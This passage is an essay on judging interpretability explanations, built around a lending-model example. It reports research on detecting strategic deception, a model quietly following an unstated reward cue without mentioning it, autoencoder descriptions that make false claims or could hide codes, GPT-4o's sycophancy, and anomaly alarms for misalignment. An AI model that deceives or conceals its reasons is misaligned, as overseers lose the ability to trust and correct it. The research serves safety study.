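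Marks gives an example from his own work. He and his colleagues wanted to classify biographies by profession, but profession and gender always went together in their training data. They looked inside a language model for units that seemed related to gender, removed them, and trained a classifier that relied much less on gender. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. He now worries that his method is only an elaborate way of deleting words, and says he will keep worrying until someone finds a task where his method works and deleting words does not.

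A proxy task can also stop measuring what people care about. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that detects a lie only when the model writes that it is about to lie. It could get a perfect score on a test with many such admissions and still miss every strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable review of the team's approach, calls this the approach's main risk, because the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to stop matching the real goal.

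The team recommends trying to break one's own proxy, testing on different kinds of data, and replacing the task when it no longer tracks the goal. Data that included deception without an admission would reveal the lie detector's flaw. But researchers would need to know that the model is lying in those cases, which they find hard to establish for strategic deception. They can plant the deception themselves and risk making it unrealistically easy to find, or look for natural cases and be less sure whether the model is lying.

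### The loan example as a task

The lender wants officers to find wrongful refusals. They find 12 of 40 with the debt rule and 12 of 40 without it, so the explanation fails, regardless of what the officers think of it or how well it matches the model. The test is too small to show that the rule has no effect. If the two results came from separate samples of 40, the true difference could plausibly be up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. The explanation still fails because, on this view, the analyst has to show that it helps.

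The rule did help officers predict the model's decisions, raising their success rate from 70 to 90 per cent. However, the easiest way to predict the model's decision on an application is to run the model on it, which would be right every time. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about their own predictions, which they consider useful only as a test. The debt rule would still be useful if officers had to advise customers who had not yet filled in an application. The lender should then compare it with other quick aids, such as a table of past decisions by income and debt.

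Following Bob's example, the analyst might look at the training data before doing any more work on the model. If the data contained very few self-employed borrowers, the lender could collect more records and retrain the model. The analyst could also give officers the files of past borrowers who resembled each refused applicant and had repaid their loans. If the files helped officers find 20 of the 40 wrongful refusals, the lender would have good reason to use them instead of the explanation, even though nobody would understand the model any better.

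In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that ordinary machine-learning methods are better for problems that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. Some wrongful refusals are hard to detect, because the lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. The 40 known cases are therefore a proxy too. If experienced officers identified them by reading the files, they are cases such officers can recognise, and a method that finds all 40 might still miss wrongful refusals that nobody has noticed.

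## The view that no person needs to understand the explanation

On this view, an explanation of how a model produces its behaviour is good enough once it passes a formal or automated check, even if it is too long or too strange for anyone to follow. This standard still requires an explanation, whereas judging an explanation by its usefulness can leave the lender with only a method that works.

This view is appealing partly because a program's score is easier to compare than a person's sense of insight. Christiano (2023) complained in *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors* that interpretability research usually aims at an informal human understanding of a model, which makes its results hard to evaluate. Many people are also drawn to this view because they doubt that anyone can understand a large network.

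### Whether short, accurate explanations exist

An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress terabytes into a paragraph. If it were possible, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller. They also expect a short explanation to lose the edge cases, because much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule gets right, and these are often where the risks are. The debt rule, for example, is short partly because it leaves out what the model does with self-employed applicants.

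People who hold this view add that the work of explaining models has been slow. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months looking for the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, so the explanation was only partial.

This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against a short explanation of a particular behaviour. Many of a large model's weights presumably store facts, and a person doesn't need to read the full list of capitals to understand that the model looks up a country's capital. So we can't infer from the size of the file how long an explanation of one dangerous behaviour would have to be.

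Hendrycks and Hiscott compare models with the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule, and recommend studying and controlling patterns of activity across many neurons. They don't propose that machines read the explanations instead of people, but if accurate explanations have to be long, that is a reason to let a program read them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposite conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The idea comes from computer science, where any universal computer can simulate any other. Perhaps minds above a certain level can likewise understand one another. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call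 alien concepts, which no amount of teaching could convey to a person.

They give no arguments for the principle and leave the class of complexity for others to define, but they think a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers in mechanistic interpretability reconsider what they work on. Hendrycks and Hiscott could still be right about length if the principle is true. The principle allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools, so an explanation of 200,000 pages might satisfy it.

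In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives a more practical reply. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would dispute the word "designed", since training sets the weights, but they agree that researchers can measure every value inside a network exactly, change it, and repeat the experiment perfectly. This access makes explanations much easier to test, though not necessarily shorter.

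Potts accepts that current methods may not be good enough and that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or repair it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

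### Proofs about a small model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation into something a computer can check. They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

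The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest one usually gets most of the attention.

Their proofs have two parts. One is a program, C, that calculates a score from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that for every network M of this design,

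C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Whatever score C produces is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C, and a proof is tight if the guarantee is close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing C, which include these:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
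|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input checked | About 140 trillion | 99.92 per cent |
| Part of the explanation | About 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
| The whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2 per cent |

The middle proof is shorter because it needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The researchers showed that if a network of this design is right on every such simplified version of an input, it is also right on the original input. The shortest proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, so it doesn't need to check many combinations separately. That finding is only approximately true, so the guarantee is weaker.

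A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of a model do as much harm as they can. This makes it much stricter than the circuit tests that used average activity, but it also means that a wrong explanation can lead only to a low guarantee, not a false one. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of similar length and found that guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. A computer can therefore partly assess how faithful an explanation is without a person judging whether it makes sense.

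The main obstacle was small errors that have no known pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves a hundred errors, each of which could push the result up or down by 1. If they are independent, they will usually add up to about 10 in one direction or the other. A proof that cannot rule out all of them pushing in the same direction has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately. The worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

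A successful proof establishes that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy on a specified set of inputs. Nobody has to read the millions of operations in the proof. People had to understand the network to write these proofs, but in principle the explanation could come from any source. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method as a verifier program that takes a model's weights and any causal explanation of the model, and returns a worst-case guarantee. The lender could then set a stopping rule by choosing the lowest guarantee it would accept and the most computation it would pay for.

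### Best guesses and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, funded this work but thinks that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. The reason ARC gives in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though that is an excellent guess because the digits show no pattern.

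ARC wants explanations of networks to use guesses of this kind. A heuristic explanation describes some of a network's structure and estimates how the network will behave by assuming it has no other structure. A later discovery can overturn the estimate, but not a proof. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were.

To judge such an explanation, ARC asks how surprising the network's behaviour remains once one has it. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and

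total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that just happened to work out. Counting them prevents an analyst from explaining everything by listing every fact about the network.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each true or false, that always outputs "true". There are 256 combinations of inputs, so without an explanation its behaviour has a surprise of 256 bits. The first thing to notice is that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. That observation costs 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and lowers the total to

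1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits.

The next part of the explanation is that the NOT gates follow the same pattern in the top and bottom halves of the circuit. Stating this adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise, so the total hardly changes. The last part is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. The two halves therefore always give opposite answers, so one of them must be true. Stating this adds 7 bits and removes all the remaining surprise, for a total of 23 bits.

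An analyst who stopped as soon as an addition barely lowered the total surprise would have stopped at 107 bits, because the pattern of NOT gates is useful only together with the next pattern. ARC's better criterion is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, both in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, however, the amount of optimisation is usually uncertain, and the number of bits in its weights is only an upper limit.

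Under this criterion, an explanation can be long by human standards. If a network has memorised a long list of unrelated facts, and nothing shorter accounts for its answers, the list is a good enough explanation.

### Surprise accounting for the loan model

The calculation can be done in simplified form for the lender. Its model refuses half of all applicants, so without an explanation the 1,000 decisions are as unpredictable as 1,000 coin tosses. Suppose the debt rule takes 30 bits to state and gets 60 decisions wrong. The analyst then adds a second 30-bit clause, which sets a higher limit for self-employed applicants and cuts the errors to 20. A third 30-bit clause would remove five more errors.

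| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Debt rule, 60 errors | 30 | 327 | 357 |
| With the self-employed clause, 20 errors | 60 | 141 | 201 |
| With a third clause, 15 errors | 90 | 112 | 202 |

The self-employed clause adds 30 bits and saves 186, so it is worth including. The third clause adds slightly more than it saves. A computer could continue this search through rules with thousands of clauses, whether or not a loan officer could read the result.

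The debt rule only has to fit the model's decisions, whereas ARC wants to deduce a model's behaviour from its weights. That is much harder, even for networks far smaller than any lender would use.

### Models with a few hundred parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

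The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input, and is wrong on about one input in 13,000. ARC's explanation divides the possible inputs into regions and shows from the weights that the network is almost always right in each. The explanation uses about 40 bits. More than half of them, 11 per pair, come from two pairs of values that must be equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

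A network with 32 parameters was harder, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands that network. The next one ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do; one, for example, roughly tracks the largest number so far. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But the handmade network has more neurons than the trained one, and the researchers could not match most of them to parts of the trained network. They also could not use what they knew to calculate the trained network's accuracy.

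Many interpretability researchers would probably have published the explanation of those five neurons as a success. By ARC's standard it is incomplete, because it does not account for how well the network performs.

ARC also has an easier target, which is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as testing it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. Testing is hard to beat because a random sample of 1,000 inputs would usually give the accuracy of the 432-parameter network to within about a percentage point, and running such a small network 1,000 times takes very little computation. ARC would regard matching the precision of testing as a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult.

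These results suggest that explaining a model is still hard when no person needs to understand the explanation. The 432-parameter network is small enough to print on a page, but the researchers failed to explain it by either a machine's standard or their own. ARC expects success to require an algorithm that finds explanations, rather than a person who looks for features. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but says it may not be "interpretability".

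### Descriptions that other models read

A language model can also take the place of the human reader. Researchers often do this with features, because a sparse autoencoder may produce far too many for people to examine. One model describes what the passages that strongly activate a feature have in common, for example "mentions of unpaid debt". Another model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's real activity.

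This is like the test in which people predict a model's outputs, except that a machine predicts the model's internal activity. A high score shows that the description roughly predicts when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the model's answer. A description based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly may also fit weaker examples badly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied a similar idea to all of a model's activity at one layer and one point in a text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives this activity as a list of numbers, h, and describes it in English. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. If ĥ is its attempt and h̄ is the average activity over many texts, the score is

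1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries of the surrounding text, which gives them a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, and the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

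The score doesn't require the description to be readable. In some early runs that skipped the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. Someone who thinks that no person needs to understand an explanation has no obvious reason to object, since the reconstructor could use the gibberish well enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted readable descriptions, so they added the training on summaries. They also checked the finished system for hidden codes by paraphrasing its descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

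A description can also score well without being true. The verbalizer often made false claims about the text given to the model, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentioned. It did this about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, although reconstruction had improved a great deal. The researchers tried to detect false claims by deleting claims one at a time and checking the reconstructor's output. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Broad themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred at several points in a text compared with those that appeared once.

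Claims about what the model is thinking are even harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. An outside test of the method, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, does not classify even implausible descriptions as false. If the verbalizer mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, the mention is unlikely to reflect the model's computation, but nobody can rule out that it does.

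Interventions give some better evidence. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 implied that it would get a reward for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the model's activity at one point in the instructions, changing the reward to a penalty. They turned both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This suggests that the description had captured something the model was using.

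The descriptions have also led people to real faults. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it began its reply, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The machine's score could not have shown that this explanation was right. The researchers knew because they understood the description and found the faulty data.

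### Trusting the checker and choosing what it checks

Even when no person reads the explanation, someone has to trust whatever does. This is easiest with a proof, because a proof checker follows fixed rules, and experts can examine it once and then use it on any number of proofs they never read. ARC compares its heuristic estimators to proof checkers because an estimator also takes a formal statement and a set of arguments about it. But an estimator's answer can change when someone supplies another argument, so trusting the answer also requires trusting that the search for arguments was thorough.

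A reconstructor is a harder case because it is a shortened copy of the model under study and nobody understands how it works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may report honestly even when the model would deceive, because training rewards the verbalizer for conveying everything in the model's activity. That is a reasonable hope, but the evidence for it has to come from cases where people already know the answer.

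People also have to decide what to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Surprise accounting involves a similar choice. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative is an AND gate, but it would take 3 bits if there were eight kinds of gate to choose from. The 30 bits for each of the lender's clauses also depend on the language the analyst writes them in.

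Defenders of machine checks can reply that a specification is much easier to understand than a network. This is true when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues could say exactly what counts as a right answer, and they treated every input as equally likely. A lender cannot do the same for wrongful refusals, because whether an applicant would have repaid is a fact about her life that cannot be deduced from the model's weights. The lender also does not know who will apply next year. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that people need explanations precisely when they cannot fully specify what they want, and in those cases a formal check has no complete specification to test against.

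ARC hopes to avoid part of this problem by using explanations to detect anomalies. The idea is to explain a model's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when the model reaches an answer in a way the explanation does not cover, so nobody would have to define in advance everything that could go wrong. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director says its main aim is to find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect and address misalignment. For the lender, such an alarm might pick out the applicants whom the model refuses for an unusual reason, but a loan officer would still have to decide whether the reason was a good one.

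## Whether feeling that one understands goes with predicting and deciding better

A loan officer who has to judge the model's reason for a refusal needs to know whether she has understood it. The weak form of the comprehension rule relies on her own report, while the strong form tests her, usually on whether she can predict the model's decisions. A lender cares about those predictions mainly because it expects people who can predict a model to make better decisions with it. Experiments have found that feeling that one understands a model, predicting its decisions and making good decisions with it are less closely related than either form of the rule requires.

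### Feeling and the ability to explain

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people understand everyday things as well as they think they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

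The drop can be fairly small. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices from 1 to 7, explain one of them, and rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell, with a test statistic of t = −4.62. This implies an average fall of

4.62 / √240 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations,

where the standard deviation measures how much the change varied from person to person. A good many participants probably kept their original rating or raised it.

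Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain the illusion. The illusion may arise because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants instructions, and an account of short-range radio waves would not help her. Meyers and colleagues mention other possible causes, including that people attend to a device's visible parts and forget the hidden ones.

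The debt rule could cause the same confusion. It is a procedure in which an officer divides debt by income and compares the result with 40 per cent. She may judge quite accurately whether she can do that. But on a questionnaire about whether she understands how the model works, she might give herself a 6 because she knows how to use the rule.

Researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), the philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues that scientists may be subject to it too, and that the sense of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay by Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), describes a famous case. In the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation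 would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

These findings show that people overrate their ability to explain, but not that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is true. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued for this second claim in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). He traced the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. Both can produce the feeling even when the explanation is wrong. An officer who hears that the model refuses people with high debts may look back over a pile of refusals and find them all obvious. She might have found them just as obvious if the analyst had told her that the model counts missed payments.

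The feeling could still be reliable for people who soon discover their mistakes. A mechanic who wrongly thinks she understands an engine finds out when her repair fails, and over the years her confidence may come to match her knowledge. A loan officer gets much less of this feedback, because she never sees whether the people she refused would have repaid.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that people don't have time to investigate everything, so they treat a sense of clarity as a signal that they have investigated a matter enough and can stop. This resembles satisficing, except that the threshold is a feeling and people may not notice that they have set one. Nguyen thinks relying on this feeling leaves people open to manipulation. Genuine understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on to others.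 Someone who wants to persuade people can offer a system of ideas that gives them the same sense of ease. The system doesn't have to be accurate, so the persuader has an advantage over an honest explainer. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical measures that bureaucracies use.

Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to please people can deceive them without intending to. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a milder version in science, where a plausible and satisfying explanation can discourage researchers from looking deeper even when they know it is incomplete. They say it is natural to stop there if the explanation is useful, and that incomplete explanations have led to many scientific advances. They object to people believing they understand more than they do.

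Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated themselves before anyone had explained anything to them, but the loan officers have been given an explanation, which may make the problem worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews earlier research on learning and suggests that people are particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. They may think they understand the underlying mechanism when they only understand what they can observe.

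### Felt understanding and predicting a model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Michael Chromik and colleagues, 2021) was the first direct test with an AI model. It used Shapley explanations, which score how much each piece of information pushed a particular decision up or down. Each explanation covers one decision, so users have to work out the model's general behaviour themselves. Forty people did this in supervised sessions and another 107 online. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

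In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A hundred of them got no explanation. Another hundred learned how a transparent model worked. It gave each fact about the applicant a number of points and approved the loan if the total was high enough. The other 200 got explanations of a small neural network. Half of them saw Shapley scores, and half saw counterfactuals, which told them how much the amount or length of the loan would have to change for the network to approve it.

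Participants rated their own abilities from 1 to 7, then answered two questions about each ability. Some questions were about how to change the application to improve its chances. Others were about what the algorithm would do if a fact about the applicant were different, such as the number of earlier loans the bank had approved.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the application | Correct answers, out of 2 | Felt able to predict other cases | Correct answers, out of 2 |
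|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| Shapley scores | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

The Shapley scores made people feel more able to predict other cases and to change the application, but their answers were no better than those of people given no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that participants learned which facts had mattered and wrongly thought they therefore knew what to change. Counterfactuals did help people change the application. They also made people feel more able to predict other cases but made their predictions worse, perhaps because they drew attention to the amount and length of the loan and away from everything else.

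Someone who always guessed between the two substantive answers would get one out of two right on average. Most groups did worse than this on at least one ability, partly because "I don't know" counted as wrong. Some of the algorithm's behavior was also contrary to common sense. Asking for €3,500 improved the applicant's chances but asking for €1,000 did not, so people who relied on what they already knew about banks would have got that question wrong. Such questions are the most useful for testing an explanation, because people cannot answer them well without it.

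Felt understanding was some guide to performance in this experiment, since the points system raised both the ratings and the scores on every ability that John-Mathews measured. However, a lender that relied on ratings to choose between explanations could easily choose the worse one. People given counterfactuals and people given the points system rated their ability to change the application almost identically, but those with the points system answered more questions correctly. On a separate pair of questions, about which facts had counted for or against the applicant, people given Shapley scores got more answers right than people given the points system, although the points system left people feeling that they understood the algorithm better.

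These results were preliminary, the study tested each ability with only two questions, and the refusal was imaginary. People given the points system could probably also work out several answers from the points. This does not weaken the finding about Shapley scores and counterfactuals, because a good explanation should contain the answers to the questions people will ask of it.

People can also understand more than they feel they do. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, describe earlier work on university admissions in which explanations that revealed the whole model improved people's test results but may have overwhelmed them and lowered their sense of understanding. A later study used similar explanations in finance and found the reverse. Schmude and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lay users preferred visual explanations but did better with written ones.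 Because the gap between felt and real understanding changes in size and even direction with the explanation and the subject, a lender can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, such as a higher threshold for felt understanding.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods by how much each helped people predict a model's outputs, and found that people's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), by Rong, Leemann and colleagues, reviewed 97 papers with user studies from the previous five years. It found that explanations increased people's sense that they understood, but had mixed effects on their understanding when it was tested.

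### Explanations written by a language model

These studies mostly used charts, lists of scores and simple rules. Language models can now explain such charts in fluent prose, which might help people understand them or only strengthen their feeling that they do. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven visual explanations of AI models, including one for credit risk. Everyone saw each picture once on its own and once with a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

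On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points when people had the text, and trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26. Felt understanding increased for all seven pictures, and it increased most among people who rarely used explanation tools. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave slightly larger increases.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the models' behavior, find their errors or make better decisions. They acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only given them an illusion of it, and that their results fit both possibilities. They recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks, especially where the stakes are high. The study shows that current language models can make people feel they understand more, which is a reason to be more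 careful with people's ratings of their own understanding.

They estimated that the increase in felt understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point increase in trust. This does not prove that one caused the other, because people who liked the text may have rated both higher. But if feeling that they understood did make people more trusting, and some of that understanding was illusory, then some of the trust was unwarranted.

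The texts may also have raised trust in other ways. Truss and colleagues had told the language model to present the pictures as support for human decisions and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. One picture came from a factory where an AI system highlights possible faults on circuit boards. The model's explanation of it ends with the statement that such pictures had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. A participant who read this could reasonably trust the system more without understanding any better how the system works.

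It is also unclear how closely people read the texts. They spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance, and 53 of the 128 people failed at least one check on their attention or honesty. The increases were similar among the 75 who passed every check, so carelessness alone does not explain them.

### Predicting a model and deciding better

Predicting a model's outputs is a harder test than rating one's own understanding, and explanations help with it less often than their developers hoped. Of the methods Hase and Bansal tested, LIME's simple equations helped people predict models that used tables of data. A method that showed people similar examples helped them predict how a change to the input would affect the output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), by Julien Colin and colleagues, reports a later and much larger experiment,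 in which 1,150 people took part and the explanations highlighted the important parts of an image. The highlights helped people predict the model when it was biased or used a visual strategy that untrained people would not know, but they did not help people understand its failures on a large collection of everyday photographs.

Even when an explanation helps people predict an AI system's answers, it may not help them make better decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations from a system that answered questions about the fat content of meals. Some participants used the explanations to predict the system's answers, while others answered the questions themselves with the system's help. The results of the prediction task did not indicate which explanations would help people answer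 correctly. People's trust in the system and their preferences between explanations also did not match how well they did.

One reason is that a person has to follow the AI system's reasoning even to a wrong answer in order to predict it, but to decide well she has to notice when the system is wrong and depart from it. The debt rule helps loan officers predict refusals but gives them no way to tell when a refusal is wrong.

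Explanations can make errors harder to notice. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people worked with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were on tasks such as judging whether product reviews were positive. They did better with the system's help than alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

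That experiment used AI systems much less capable than current ones, but later work with a language model found the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers came with supporting explanations, people relied more on correct and incorrect answers alike. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

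### Better scores without better judgement

If people accept an AI system's answers more readily, their overall accuracy can rise even though they have become no better at spotting its mistakes. Let a be the proportion of cases in which the system is right, r the proportion of its right answers that people accept, and w the proportion of its wrong answers that they accept. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right one, so

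accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

Suppose an explanation makes people more trusting and raises both r and w by d. Their accuracy then changes by

d × (2a − 1),

which is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time.

For example, if a system is right in 80 per cent of cases, and people accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, their accuracy is 72 per cent. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises to 78 per cent, but people catch only 30 per cent of the system's mistakes, down from 40 per cent. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation had improved its officers' judgement, even though they were turning away more applicants with a good case.

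Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which found that explanations improve people's performance. But it also found that people who had an AI system's explanations did no better than people who had only its predictions, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from the predictions.

A larger meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the system made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about long explanations from current language models, but they cover most kinds of explanation a lender might use for a model like the one in the loan example.

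Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Julian Senoner and colleagues compared factory inspectors who checked circuit boards using an AI system's quality score with inspectors who also saw a map of the suspicious areas. Inspectors with the map found 93 per cent of the defects, compared with 82 per cent for those without it. Accuracy averaged over good and defective boards also rose, which implies that inspectors with the map wrongly rejected fewer good boards too.

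The map probably helped because it shows an inspector where to look, and she can then see for herself whether a component is missing. A loan officer can check that an applicant's debt exceeds 40 per cent of her income, but this only confirms that the rule applies, and the officer still cannot see whether the applicant would repay. An explanation that pointed the officer to evidence she could check, such as documented income that the model had ignored, would be more likely to help.

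A bad explanation can also do harm after people stop using the AI system. Truss and colleagues describe studies in which the system's advice was correct but its explanation was wrong. People learned faulty reasoning from the explanation and kept using it afterwards. An evaluation that measured only the decisions people made with the system would not have detected this.

### Whether a test repairs the rule

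People who favour comprehension as the standard can reply to much of this evidence that the illusion shrinks when someone has to demonstrate her understanding. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults recognise the illusion when they give explanations. Chromik's participants also lowered their ratings after an examination. The lender could therefore ask each officer to explain the rule, or predict some decisions, before she rates her understanding.

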